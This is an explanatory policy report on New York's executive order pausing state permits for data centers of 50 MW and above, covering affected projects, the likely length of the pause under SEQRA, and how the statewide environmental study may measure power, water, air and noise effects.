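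STAMP appears to have been one of them. WRVO's *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reported that, the day before the signing, more than 30 state legislators and several organizations urged DEC to hold any permit approvals for the site until the developer had met environmental and cultural review requirements. They would have had little reason to ask if DEC had already issued every permit. A campaign page from NY Renews, a coalition that opposes the project, refers to a revised SEQRA application dated April 6, so the environmental review was still going on in the spring.

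The most direct statement comes from another group of opponents, allies of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, whose territory is close to the park. They said in Orleans Hub's *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers* (2026) that DEC had not deemed Stream's applications complete. If so, the pause stops the applications. But the group has an interest in that answer, and the statement did not come from DEC. BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in Buffalo, reported that lawyers for the county's economic development agency were still reviewing the order's language on July 14.

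The project has not been abandoned. Ashley (2026), in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*, reports that the hydrogen company Plug Power is selling Stream land at the park for $142 million, with a final closing deadline in March 2027, and that its chief executive said after the signing that the sale would proceed. A land sale needs no DEC permit, and a buyer who expects the pause to end in 2027 has reason to go ahead. The order has no exemption for named projects, although the headline of an early December Compute Forecast article, *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*, presents the development as one. The article itself opens by calling the proposal a test of the state's restrictions. An exception would require a complete application or a finding that Stream needs no discretionary permit, and the evidence above suggests that Stream has neither.

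### Lansing, Cayuga Lake

The Lansing proposal is harder to classify because it is unclear which DEC permits it needs. TeraWulf, a data center developer, plans to build on the site of the former Cayuga Power Plant. Reports of the project's size range from 150 to 400 MW, and *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026) puts the current plan at up to about 300 MW. All of these figures are well over 50 MW.

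DEC issued one permit for the site on April 13, 2026, three months before the order. It allows Cayuga Operating Company, a TeraWulf affiliate that owns the land, to take up to 1,008,000 gallons of lake water a day until April 30, 2031. That is the amount the site's 700-gallon-a-minute service pump would draw running nonstop. The Cornell Daily Sun's *TeraWulf Affiliate Approved to Draw 1 Million Gallons Per Day* (2026) lists the permitted uses as system maintenance, sump pumping and dust control, but not cooling computers. John Dennis, a co-founder of a local group that opposes the data center, told the paper that the company could not legally transfer the permit to TeraWulf, which would have to apply for its own.

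The permit was a renewal. *Tompkins County urges state to block TeraWulf permit* (2026) reported that in January county legislators asked DEC to reject it and require a new application with a full environmental review. If DEC had agreed, the new application would probably still have been incomplete in July, and the pause would have stopped it if DEC had tied it to the data center.

TeraWulf may no longer need much lake water. Its earlier plan included up to 700,000 gallons a day for mist cooling in hot weather, according to opponents' petition in Rochester Beacon's *Data center opponents see executive order as partial win* (2026). The plan as revised in November has one building instead of four, with air-cooled equipment and a closed loop of fluid that takes no lake water for routine cooling, so the project is less likely to need a new water withdrawal permit. Other parts of the project may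 still need permits. The petition describes a new power line through wetlands, and TeraWulf said in July that it was looking at generating power on the site, which would probably require an air permit if the plant burned fuel.

If the data center needs a discretionary permit, the pause almost certainly applies. The project still faced environmental review in December, and TeraWulf did not expect to submit its updated plans and technical studies until February 2027, so under the SEQRA rule an application for the data center was very unlikely to have been complete in July 2026. Allison DeSario of No Data Center FLX, a group fighting the project, said that month that TeraWulf had no permits "from anyone", only a favorable zoning decision.

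TeraWulf told Rochester Beacon that the order "does not change our expectations", because it had always seen the project as a multi-year development. That claim is about the schedule and would hold even if DEC kept the applications for a year. *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) reported that by September the company was saying the order would not stop the project. This could mean either that the project needs none of the paused permits or that the company can wait for them. The opponents' November statement, readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026), calls it unclear whether the pause affects the site.

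The town may settle the matter before DEC does. In November the Lansing Town Board voted 3–2 for a zoning change that would bar data centers. Landowners filed a written protest. If the signers own at least 20% of the affected land, state law can require approval by three-fourths of the board. The ban would then need four of the five votes and would fail.

### Proposals with nothing on file

Some developers had not applied to DEC when the order took effect. Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, formerly the cryptocurrency miner Greenidge, wants to turn its upstate mine into a data center and has asked for another 200 MW from the grid, according to Gothamist's *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*. DEC told reporters it had received no new applications for the change of use but would not say whether the pause applied, according to WRVO's *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data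 center* (2026).

Since Vulcan had filed nothing, it cannot use the exception for complete applications. It could argue that swapping one kind of computer for another inside existing buildings is not "construction or expansion". That argument would be much harder to make for new buildings or for a site that adds 200 MW.

The developers of the proposed Kenwood data center in Albany said in August that they had submitted no formal applications and did not yet know how many megawatts they would need, according to WAMC's *Kenwood data center developers try to assuage community concerns* (2026). They can still choose a design under 50 MW or one that needs no discretionary DEC permit. Otherwise, they can pursue the zoning changes they need from the city, but their DEC applications will wait until the pause ends.

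## How long the pause lasts

The pause lasts until DPS submits the final GEIS, the statewide study of data centers, along with a findings statement giving the agency's conclusions from the study. Hochul's office expects this to take up to a year, which would mean by July 14, 2027. The pause has no fixed end date, so if the study is late, it continues without being renewed. On the assumptions worked through below, it could end between May 2027 and spring 2028, though the order does not rule out a later date.

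### Where the one-year figure comes from

The figure comes from the governor's press release. On the day of the signing, Phillips Lytle compared the release with the order and found that the order sets no deadline for the final GEIS or the findings. Davis Wright Tremaine also found no deadline, and Davis Polk warned clients that DEC is holding their applications for "an indefinite period".

Kosek and Lee give two different answers on how long the pause lasts. They first write that DPS must submit the final impact statement within 12 months of the order, but a few lines later they write that the pause ends with DPS's findings, "not a calendar date", and that the one-year figure "is a target". The second answer is almost certainly right. The order does contain a 12-month deadline, but Phillips Lytle, Davis Polk and Hodgson Russ all say it applies to DEC's report on its water withdrawal rules.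 Kosek and Lee do not mention that report, so they probably applied its deadline to the impact statement by mistake.

The pause ends when DPS finishes the study, whether or not the water report is done or any agency has adopted new rules for data centers. Hochul, however, has said that the pause would end once the new policy was in place.

### The steps before the pause can end

The PSC is conducting the study in Case 26-E-0045, its proceeding on how very large electricity users connect to the grid and who pays. The study must follow DEC's SEQRA regulations, 6 NYCRR Part 617, whose current text is in *State Environmental Quality Review* (2026).

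| Step | What Part 617 requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive declaration | A written decision that the action may significantly harm the environment | Done |
| Draft scope | A list of proposed topics, with a chance for public input | Issued September 17; comments closed November 4 |
| Final scope | Due within 60 days of the draft scope | No report of one |
| Draft statement | No time limit when the agency writes it itself | Still to come |
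| Public comment | At least 30 days, and at least 10 days after any hearing | Still to come |
| Public hearing | 15 to 60 days after the draft statement, with 14 days' notice | Still to come |
| Final statement | Due 45 days after the hearing or 60 days after the draft, whichever is later, but the agency can take longer | Still to come |
| Findings statement | At least 10 days after the final statement | Still to come |

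Part 617 normally leaves the agency to decide whether to hold a hearing on a draft statement, but the order requires one.

The PSC could issue findings as early as 40 days after publishing the draft statement. To do so, it would have to hold the hearing within 20 days, close comments on day 30, and publish the final statement that same day. In practice it will need longer, because the final statement must respond to every substantive comment.

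The maximum periods are flexible. Part 617 lets an agency extend the deadline for the final environmental impact statement if it needs more time to prepare the statement adequately. *Preparation of environmental impact statement*, the SEQRA section in New York's Environmental Conservation Law, also directs agencies to vary the time periods to fit other procedures for the same decision.

A new two-year limit on impact statements, which Hochul signed into law in May 2026, probably does not apply to this study. Sive, Paget & Riesel's *New York Enacts Substantial Reforms to SEQRA* (2026) describes the limit as covering actions related to permits, and BCLP's *New York State budget law narrows SEQRA* describes it as covering only actions that involve an application for a permit or authorization. No such application prompted this study. If the limit did apply, and the PSC made its positive declaration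 in September 2026, the study would be due in September 2028.

### The scope and the request for more time

The PSC first gave the public about 30 days, until October 20, to comment on the draft scope. On October 16, 56 state legislators led by Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles asked Hochul and PSC Chair Rory Christian for a 120-day comment period and five public hearings. Their announcement, New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026), argued that few New Yorkers knew they could comment on such a technical document. A 120-day period would have run until mid-January 2027.

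The PSC granted a much shorter extension. *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*, a campaign page from the Natural Resources Defense Council, gives November 4 as the closing date for comments, 15 days after the original. None of the accounts includes a formal reply to the legislators or mentions hearings on the scope. Part 617 did not require hearings, since written comments are enough at this stage.

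Part 617 lets a person raise an issue after the final scope is set by explaining in writing why it matters and why it did not come up earlier. The agency must then address the comment in the draft statement or attach it as an appendix. The legislators therefore overstated the rule when they warned in their announcement that the study cannot cover anything missing from the final scope. But an attached comment is much less useful than an analysis, so critics who think the draft scope is too narrow have good reason to press for changes now.

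The PSC appears to have missed the deadline for a final scope, which was November 16, 60 days after September 17. On that day Earthjustice was still calling the document a draft scope, in readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), and no account from the following weeks mentions a final one. Missing the deadline has little consequence here. Part 617 lets a private developer who is waiting for a final scope go ahead on the basis of the draft, but in this case the PSC is waiting for a scope that it must issue itself.

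### How the white paper could delay the findings

The PSC opened the large-load proceeding five months before Hochul signed Executive Order 62, and the proceeding has a separate timetable. The PSC's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026) required DPS staff to hold at least one technical conference by the end of 2026 and to publish a white paper, with recommendations on connecting large loads, by February 12, 2027. DPS held the conference on October 28, and Earthjustice has asked for a second one on renewable power. The PSC's secretary can extend the white paper's deadline.

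SEQRA requires neither the conference nor the white paper, so the PSC could in principle finish the study without them. But Part 617 requires an agency's findings to give a rationale for its decision, and the main decision here is which connection and cost rules to adopt. The PSC will find it hard to explain that decision before it has the staff's recommendations.

Part 617 also lets an agency issue its findings and its decision together. If the PSC does so, the pause will last until the PSC is ready to decide on the white paper. The PSC must first take public comments, usually for 60 days after a notice in the *State Register*, the state's weekly bulletin of proposed rules. If the white paper comes out in mid-February, the PSC is unlikely to decide before late April or May. A late white paper, or a dispute over who pays for the grid, could delay the findings and therefore every paused permit.

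### An early and a late finish

The early case assumes that the PSC adopts a final scope by December 18, 2026, and that its staff and consultants write the draft statement in about eleven weeks. It also assumes that the PSC holds the hearing 30 days after publishing the draft, meets the 45-day deadline for the final statement, and issues findings at the first opportunity.

In the late case, the final scope comes out at the end of January 2027 and drafting takes eight months, partly so that the study can reflect the white paper and the comments on it. The PSC holds the hearing on the last permitted day, finishes the statement four months later, and issues findings four weeks after that.

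| Step | Early case | Late case |
|---|---|---|
| Final scope | December 18, 2026 | January 29, 2027 |
| Draft statement | March 3, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| Hearing | April 2, 2027 | November 30, 2027 |
| Comments close | April 12, 2027 | December 10, 2027 |
| Final statement | May 17, 2027 | March 31, 2028 |
| Findings, and end of the pause | May 27, 2027 | April 28, 2028 |
| Compared with July 14, 2027 | Seven weeks early | Nine and a half months late |

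The length of the pause depends mostly on the drafting time. Eleven weeks is very short for a statewide study of energy, water, air and noise. The study also has more to cover because regulations that took effect on June 12, 2026, require agencies to consider whether an action would add to a disproportionate pollution burden in a disadvantaged community (Spencer and Phillips, 2026, *State Environment Review Amendments Take Effect*).

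The pause could still end in July 2027. If the hearing comes 30 days after the draft statement, the final statement 45 days after the hearing and the findings 10 days after that, the process takes 85 days from the draft. To finish by July 14, the PSC would have to publish the draft by about April 20, 2027. If it publishes later, the pause will probably last longer than the governor's one-year timeline.

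The pause could last much longer than planned, as an earlier one in New York did. In 2008 the state began holding back permits for high-volume hydraulic fracturing, a way of extracting natural gas, while DEC wrote a supplement to an older generic impact statement. DEC did not finish until 2015, and then prohibited the practice in its findings. A delay of that length is unlikely for data centers because the study is narrower and the governor wants it done within a year, but the order sets no deadline that would prevent one.

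Anyone who needs to know the exact day the pause ends can follow the docket for Case 26-E-0045, as Kosek and Lee recommend. The pause ends with the findings, which come after the final statement. The *Environmental Notice Bulletin* will carry a notice of the final statement, but Part 617 does not require one there for the findings.

### What happens to applications on hold

When the pause ends, DEC can process the applications again, but it does not have to approve them. *Time periods for department action on permit applications*, a section of New York's Environmental Conservation Law, limits how long DEC can take to decide. If the pause ended on July 14, 2027, and DEC restarted its 15-day completeness check that day, a developer with a complete application might wait until October 27 for a decision without a hearing.

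Many applications will be incomplete because they will lack the project's own draft impact statement. Where a local agency leads the project's environmental review, a developer who waits for the statewide study before starting that review could add a year or more to the delay.

The accounts don't cover how DEC will rank the backlogged applications or whether it will hire more staff. Thompson Hine expects a similar problem in the grid connection queues, where delayed projects could add to congestion once permitting resumes.

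The GEIS could also change how much environmental review a project needs. Part 617 provides for four situations:

- If a project meets the conditions and thresholds in the GEIS or its findings, it needs no further review under SEQRA.
- If the GEIS dealt with the project's effects adequately but the findings did not, the agency has to amend the findings.
- If the GEIS did not deal with them adequately, but they would not be significant, the agency issues a negative declaration.
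- If the GEIS did not deal with them adequately and they may be significant, the project needs a supplementary impact statement.

A 60 MW data center on an old industrial site, with air cooling and clean backup engines, might qualify for the first and save months. A 500 MW campus beside wetlands will probably need the supplement, because a statewide study cannot include much detail about one wetland. DLA Piper also expects closer scrutiny of the subjects that the GEIS covers, so a developer may have to revise an application that was adequate in 2026.

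### How the end date could change

Hochul can amend or revoke the order by signing another one, without a vote by the Legislature, and a later governor can do the same. If the study is late, the pause continues without any action from her. She would have to act only to end it before the findings, for example to keep to the one-year promise, or to continue it after them, perhaps until new rules take effect.

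If the governor revoked the order, DEC could resume work on the applications at once. The PSC's review would probably continue, because the PSC has already declared that its proposed action may have significant environmental effects. SEQRA generally bars an agency from adopting such an action before completing an impact statement.

The Legislature can also change the timetable by statute. Its own bill had not yet reached the governor's desk on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Kosek and Lee note that the bill's moratorium lasts one year from a fixed effective date, regardless of how far any study has progressed. If Hochul signs the bill in December 2026 without changing that term, its moratorium will last until at least December 2027. The order's pause could then end for a 50 MW project in summer 2027, but the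 project would still be unable to get its state permits.

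## How the state plans to measure environmental effects

The statewide study that DPS must finish before the pause ends could also determine how DEC reviews large data centers afterwards. The order requires the study to cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise, and whether disadvantaged communities would bear more than their share of the harm. DPS must consult DEC, according to *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large-Scale Data Centers*, a notice from ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies.

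The PSC's draft scope of September 17 is the best guide to the study so far. Published accounts of the draft list its subjects but give no units or methods, so the PSC still seems free to choose among the usual measures. That choice can change the result a great deal.

### What a statewide study can settle

A generic study works best for questions whose answers vary little from place to place. It can also add up the effects of many projects, which individual reviews do badly because each project looks small next to the whole state.

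| Effect | What the statewide study can settle | What a project's own review must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The combined effect on the state's power supply | Whether local lines and substations can carry the load |
| Water | Typical use for each type of cooling | Whether the lake, aquifer or town system can supply it |
| Air | Emission standards for generators | Pollution levels at nearby homes |
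| Noise | A limit and a way to test for it | How loud the site is compared with its surroundings |

The conditions that let a later project skip further review could include a ban on older diesel engines. But Eric Sjöstedt, a researcher at Virginia Tech, warned in Scientific American against a "blanket solution", because a data center's effects depend heavily on its location, power source and cooling system. Jonathan Koomey, who studies energy efficiency, called siting the critical question. The study will probably save developers the most work on generators and other standard equipment, and the least on water and land.

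### The draft scope

An impact statement examines an "action", something an agency proposes to do or allow, and how the agency defines it largely determines what the agency has to study. According to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), a local news report, the draft covers building and operating large data centers and possible changes to grid connections and who pays for them. *Seneca Lake Pure Waters urges stronger scrutiny of data centers’ effects* (2026) says the study will also address other large electricity users, so it could include chip factories, whose permits the order does not pause.

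The two reports give a long list of subjects:

- land, surface water, groundwater, floodplains, air, plants and wildlife;
- farmland, open space, historic resources, transportation and community character;
- public health, noise, odor, lighting and effects on disadvantaged communities;
- energy use, and whether the proposed changes support the state's climate law.

The statement would separate the effects of construction from those of operation. Construction brings trucks, dust and muddy runoff for a few years. Once a data center is operating, its demand for power and cooling water and its constant hum last for decades. A study that averaged the two phases could hide a severe but short disturbance.

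The statement would also identify harm that nobody can avoid or reduce, and compare the action with alternatives, including "no action", the only one the accounts mention. In their November 5 statement on readMedia, Earthjustice and 23 other groups complain that the draft does not specify which reforms the PSC is considering, so the public cannot tell what the PSC will compare.

### Why the "no action" baseline matters

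An environmental effect is a difference between two futures, one with the action and one without it. The future without it is the baseline. Suppose a town uses 1,000,000 gallons of water a day, and a developer wants to build a data center there. The figures are invented:

| Future | Town's water use per day |
|---|---|
| No data center | 1,000,000 gallons |
| Data center under today's rules | 1,400,000 gallons |
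| Same data center under new rules | 1,150,000 gallons |

The project under the new rules would use 250,000 fewer gallons of water a day than a data center under today's rules, so it looks harmless if that is the baseline. If the baseline is no data center, the same project adds 150,000 gallons a day, increasing the town's water use by 15%.

The 24 groups say the draft uses the more forgiving baseline because its "no action" case assumes that data center growth continues without mitigation. Almost any new rule would look like an improvement against that baseline. The groups also say the PSC has no plan to examine a New York without new or expanding data centers.

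The PSC can defend its choice of baseline. Under SEQRA's regulations, the baseline is what is likely to happen in the foreseeable future without the proposed action. If the action is a set of connection rules, data centers would keep connecting under the old rules without it. But the draft also includes the construction and operation of data centers in the action, and without that part there would be no new large data centers. The groups therefore have the better argument under the draft's own definition. The PSC could settle the matter by studying both baselines, which would take little extra work.

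A baseline that assumes continued growth also needs to specify how much. NYISO had 12,670 MW of large-load requests in May 2026 but expected at most about 2,880 MW on the system by 2040. Using the first figure would produce a power shortage more than four times as large as using the second, and would make any single project look trivial. New York City's comments, which the groups quote, ask the PSC to evaluate "the range of large load development that may occur", which is a sensible way to handle such an uncertain forecast.

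### Electricity: peak and average

Electricity use needs two measures. Peak demand, in megawatts, determines how many power plants and lines the grid needs. Total use over a year, in megawatt-hours, determines how much fuel the plants burn.

A 50 MW site that averaged 80% of its maximum, or 40 MW, would use 350,400 megawatt-hours a year, compared with 438,000 at full power. The 80% is an assumption, since a real site's average depends on its tenants and equipment. Its 50 MW peak would equal about 0.16% of the state's 2025 peak demand.

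In comments to federal regulators, the American Conservation Coalition (ACC, 2025) noted that grid studies often assume a new user draws its full peak at all times. For this site, that would overstate annual use by 25%. Planning for the average would underestimate demand on a hot afternoon, when the cooling equipment works hardest and the rest of the state is running air conditioners. Storage or an agreement to cut back at such times would reduce the strain, but a yearly total would not show the benefit.

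A data center's emissions are harder to determine than its power demand. Upstate New York gets most of its electricity from hydropower and nuclear plants, so its average emissions are low. But those plants mostly run as much as they can already, and gas plants often supply the extra power when demand rises. If an efficient gas plant emitting about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour supplied the whole 50 MW site, the site would cause about 140,000 tons of emissions a year. The estimate would be much lower if the study used the upstate average.

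The state also lacks some of the tools and data it needs. The solar trade association NYSEIA points out that New York has no clear method for estimating how much large loads raise energy costs for everyone else. Its members would gain from rules that favor solar power, but the gap it describes is easy to check. Fengqi You, a Cornell engineering professor, told Scientific American that data and transparency are "the hardest part", because figures for individual data centers are often secret or inconsistent.

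### Water: withdrawn, evaporated and used elsewhere

Water withdrawn is what a site takes from a lake, river, well or pipe. Water consumed is the part that does not return, mainly because it evaporates, and it can be much less than the amount withdrawn.

A 50 MW site at full load must shed about 1,200 megawatt-hours of heat a day. The physical properties of water give a rough estimate of how much water each cooling method would need. The cooling-tower figures assume that evaporation removes all the heat and that the operator drains a quarter of the intake to stop minerals building up.

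| Cooling method, 50 MW at full load | Withdrawn per day | Evaporated on site per day |
|---|---|---|
| Lake water used once and returned 10°F warmer | 49 million gallons | Almost none |
| Cooling towers | 630,000 gallons | 470,000 gallons |
| Closed loop cooled by air | Almost none after filling | Almost none |

The lake-cooled site would rank far above the others in a study that counted only water withdrawals, but would appear to use almost no water in one that counted only consumption. Neither measure would account for the warm water it returns to the lake. Seneca Lake Pure Waters Association, a local conservation group, asked the PSC to study changes in water temperature and harm to fish, as well as consumption, runoff and wastewater. Wastewater is also a concern with cooling towers, because the water drained from them contains concentrated minerals and treatment chemicals.

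*Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects* (Horwitt and Raffensperger, 2026) warns that a single data center may use millions of gallons of water a day. By the calculation above, a 50 MW site with cooling towers would use well below that amount, but a 300 MW site could evaporate about 2.8 million gallons on a day at full load.

Their guide also counts the water that power plants need. An efficient gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, according to a widely used estimate from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Such a plant would evaporate about 240,000 gallons to supply the 50 MW site for a day at full load, and it could be in another county. Wind and solar farms would need almost no water.

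Air cooling saves water on site, but Sjöstedt notes that closed-loop systems can use much more energy, and generating that energy may take water elsewhere. Air cooling may still be worthwhile in a town with a strained aquifer, though a developer beside a large lake might reasonably choose differently.

### DEC's review of its water rules

The order gives DEC 12 months, until July 14, 2027, to report on whether its water withdrawal rules suit data centers. Beveridge & Diamond describes the task as deciding whether DEC needs new or amended regulations, policies, reporting or guidance. The order does not require DEC to change anything.

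6 NYCRR Part 601 sets the main permit threshold at 100,000 gallons a day. Part 602 covers wells on Long Island, where the threshold is a pumping capacity above 45 gallons a minute, or 64,800 gallons a day.

Based on the Lansing proposal, a 50 MW site could fall on either side of the main threshold. Opponents said TeraWulf's earlier plan would need 700,000 gallons a day. If that figure was for 400 MW, the largest size reported, a 50 MW site of the same design would need 87,500 gallons on its worst day and might not require a permit. If it was for 300 MW, the 50 MW site would need about 117,000 gallons and would require one.

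A data center on a municipal supply generally needs no withdrawal permit of its own, and the municipality reports only its total withdrawals to the state. The 50 MW site with cooling towers could therefore take 630,000 gallons a day from a city system without appearing by name in DEC's withdrawal data. DEC would get involved only if the city needed to withdraw more than its own permit allows.

DEC's report would probably be most useful if it closed this gap. Requiring large customers to report their water use, whatever the source, would give the state the figures it lacks. Lowering the permit threshold would cover more sites that pump their own water, but not those that use town water.

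### Air: testing, blackouts and on-site power

Permits usually list air pollution in tons a year, but regulators express the pollution in the air people nearby breathe as a concentration, in parts per billion or micrograms per cubic meter. The difference matters for backup generators because they sit idle most of the time.

The 50 MW of Tier 2 diesel backup could emit 176 tons in 500 hours, but it would emit only about 4 tons a year if the operator just tested it at full power for an hour a month. The larger figure overstates pollution in an ordinary year, while the smaller one leaves out emergencies such as a two-day blackout, which would produce about 17 tons. That is a modest annual total, but it would be emitted in 48 hours, probably while other data centers in the area were running their engines too. A useful study would therefore estimate hourly pollution near the site during a blackout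 as well as tons a year.

On-site power plants are a bigger concern because they may run all year. The Sierra Club examined 12 large US projects that plan their own gas plants. *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026) reports the group's annual totals as about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and nearly 6,400 tons of fine particles. That averages about 1,080 tons of nitrogen oxides per project. The group took its figures from permit filings and other project records, so they are potential emissions and may be well above what the plants would actually emit.

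The Sierra Club's national estimates are less certain. It projects that data centers on the grid could add 170 million tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, and that gas plants serving data centers directly could emit up to 510 million. It acknowledges that utility forecasts can include speculative projects and duplicate requests, a weakness New York's queue shares. Still, its request that New York study on-site generation is reasonable, because Hochul wants data centers to bring their own power and a study of only grid connections would miss the pollution from that generation.

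### Noise and disadvantaged communities

Decibels measure sound levels on a logarithmic scale, so the levels of separate sources can't simply be added together. Two equally loud chillers are 3 decibels louder than one. Ten are 10 decibels louder than one, which most people hear as about twice as loud.

The effect of a data center's noise depends on the background level as well as the equipment. If a data center produces 45 decibels at a house where the night-time background is 35 decibels, the total rises to about 45.4, an increase of more than 10. At a house where a highway already makes the background 55 decibels, the same noise raises the total to only 55.4. Under DEC's noise guidance, increases above 6 decibels need closer analysis and increases of 10 generally need mitigation, so the same equipment could be a serious problem at the first house and negligible at the second.

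Common noise measurements can also miss sounds that bother people. A generator test may be loud for an hour but barely change the day's average, and the usual decibel scale gives little weight to the low hum of fans and transformers. The statewide study could require night-time measurements and a separate test for low-frequency sound, but it cannot predict the result at a particular house.

New York identifies disadvantaged communities by census tract, using data on pollution, health, income and climate risk. Measuring a disproportionate burden means adding a project's pollution to the pollution residents already live with. Four tons of emissions a year from generator tests may be minor in open country but more serious beside a highway, a waste plant and two other data centers. New York City asked the PSC to assess such cumulative effects, and the 24 groups filed separate comments on them.

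### What the critics get right

The draft covers the environmental effects of both construction and operation, and it lists water, air and noise. Some critics have misdescribed it. Groups that rallied outside the PSC on October 28 said the plan "only looks at the grid's ability to handle data centers", according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026). NRDC gave its supporters a form letter saying that the plan leaves out the environmental effects of construction and operation.

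The PSC likewise says that the draft already includes water, air quality, public health and community effects, according to *Who pays for AI?* (2026). The groups answer that listing these topics is not enough without a broader framework, clear responsibilities for each agency and specific protections.

NRDC's argument about the framework is strong. Phillips Lytle's *Permitting Paused for Data Centers 50 Megawatts and Above* (2026) explains that Hochul's order put the study inside the PSC's existing proceeding on grid connections. Mondaq's *New York State Public Service Commission Initiates New Proceeding* describes one of that proceeding's aims as supporting large projects that create jobs. The PSC could list noise as a subject and find that new connection rules would not change it, without studying how loud data centers are. NRDC's proposed wording would prevent this by expressly including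 the construction, expansion and operation of data centers and the state permits that govern them.

The published lists do not mention heat, vibration or effects on Indigenous nations. Kathleen Nolan, a doctor with the conservation group Catskill Mountainkeeper, asked for a study of heat and vibration, and the rally's organizers wanted the effects on Indigenous nations included. The PSC could still cover these subjects under broader headings such as public health or historic resources. The effects on Indigenous nations matter particularly at STAMP because the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's territory is nearby.

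The criticism about agency roles also holds up. The order requires DPS to work with DEC, but the 24 groups say the draft does not describe what DEC or the Department of Health will do. DPS knows utilities, while DEC has the expertise on air, water and noise. The Legislature's bill, *A. 11560*, instead gives the environmental report to DEC, which must consult DPS, the Department of Health and others. Nolan noted that both DEC and the Department of Health took part in the state's review of hydraulic fracturing. DPS could fix this and still lead the study by assigning chapters to the other agencies.

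The climate criticism is only partly right. The groups say the draft treats compliance with the state's 2019 Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act as something to consider rather than a legal duty. Under the law as enacted, agencies must "consider" whether a decision conflicts with its emission limits. But if they find a conflict, they must justify the decision in detail and identify alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. They also may not disproportionately burden disadvantaged communities. DEC relied on the law in 2021 when it refused air permits for two gas power plants. The study would therefore need to do more than state that the PSC had considered the climate.

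New York City's comments were milder than the advocacy groups'. In the passage Earthjustice quotes, the city asks the PSC to clarify "certain aspects" of the draft so that the study can take the "hard look" SEQRA requires, though Earthjustice presents the comments as pointing out similar inadequacies. The city wanted a fuller record on reliability, water, environmental justice and climate. The PSC may give the city's comments more weight because it could make the requested changes without starting again.

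### The October conference and renewable power

In a November 16 statement on readMedia, Earthjustice said that presenters at the PSC's October 28 technical conference assumed fossil fuels would supply data centers until 2035 to 2040 and did not look at the full range of renewable power, storage and policy changes. Earthjustice filed a motion on November 16 for another conference, on whether and how renewable energy could power new data centers. No ruling was reported in the following weeks.

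If the PSC uses the presenters' assumption in the impact statement, it will have decided one of the main questions before studying it. The presenters may have been realistic about how fast New York can build wind and solar farms. But renewable supply would lower a data center's carbon emissions, air pollution and off-site water use, so it belongs among the alternatives even if the PSC later finds it too slow or too expensive.

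The Legislature's bill would require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026). For the 50 MW site running on gas power, replacing a third of that power with renewables would cut carbon dioxide emissions from about 140,000 to 93,000 tons a year.

That saving is real only if the renewable power is new. If a data center signs a contract with an existing hydropower dam, the dam's former customers may turn to gas, and total emissions may not fall. Timing also matters, because a solar farm can match a third of a site's annual use but supply nothing at night. The Sierra Club's report recommends new, local clean power that can meet demand around the clock. To test that option, the PSC would have to compare supply and demand hour by hour.

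## Data centers under 50 megawatts and the Legislature's 20-megawatt bill

The pause does not apply to data centers under 50 MW. DEC still processes their permit applications, each project goes through its own SEQRA review, and the local government decides whether the land can be used for a data center. The Legislature's bill would stop new state permits for sites of 20 MW or more, but as of early December 2026 Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it.

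### What a smaller project still needs

A 35 MW data center beside a wetland needs the same DEC permit as a warehouse there, and DEC must meet its usual deadlines. Once the developer shows that the site, counting any buildings on adjoining land, cannot use 50 MW, DEC has no reason under the order to hold the application.

A town or planning board usually leads the SEQRA review, and the size of the building affects how thorough it is. In a municipality of 150,000 people or fewer, Part 617 presumes that a building with more than 100,000 square feet of floor space is likely to have significant environmental effects. Cuddy & Feder's estimate for a 50 MW data center works out to at least 3,000 square feet per megawatt. At that ratio, a 35 MW site would have 105,000 square feet, just above the threshold, and a 20 MW site would have 60,000. The presumption does not require an impact statement, but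 the board needs good reasons to skip one.

### Local bans and moratoria

Local governments have more control over these projects than DEC does. A town can refuse a special use permit, limit data centers to industrial districts or ban them, as the Lansing Town Board voted to do in November. In 2014, New York's highest court upheld two towns' zoning bans on gas drilling in *Wallach v. Town of Dryden*. The drillers had argued that the state's oil and gas law overrode local zoning, and data center developers have no comparable state law to rely on.

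A town that needs time to write rules can adopt a moratorium by local law after a public hearing. Part 617 exempts construction moratoria from environmental review, so a town can act within weeks. Courts expect the town to keep the moratorium reasonably short and use the time for planning.

In March 2018, the city of Plattsburgh stopped new commercial cryptocurrency mining for up to 18 months because miners attracted by its cheap hydropower had pushed up residents' electricity bills. It lifted the moratorium early, in 2019, after adopting new rules. Islip, a town on Long Island, has considered an 18-month ban on data centers, according to a headline published alongside *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026).

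A local moratorium can cover a 5 MW project as easily as a 500 MW one, because the town chooses the threshold. It can also stop a project that already has every DEC permit it needs.

### State rules that could reach smaller sites later

The accounts of the statewide study do not specify whether its conclusions will apply below 50 MW. If they do not, a 60 MW site that meets the study's conditions could skip further SEQRA review, while a 35 MW site of the same design would need its own full review. A planning board could still use the study's noise or generator standards as evidence. Any change to DEC's water withdrawal rules would probably apply to smaller sites too, because those rules depend on gallons, not megawatts.

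The PSC's large-load proceeding will set new connection rules, which may also apply to data centers well below 50 MW. *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, an article by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha published by Best Law Firms, describes the proceeding but gives no minimum size for a "large load". The nearest guide is NYISO's rules, under which it studies new loads above 10 MW if they connect at 115 kilovolts or more, and loads of at least 80 MW if they connect at a lower voltage. If the PSC used the same limits, a 35 MW data center would be a large load on a 115-kilovolt line but not on a lower-voltage one.

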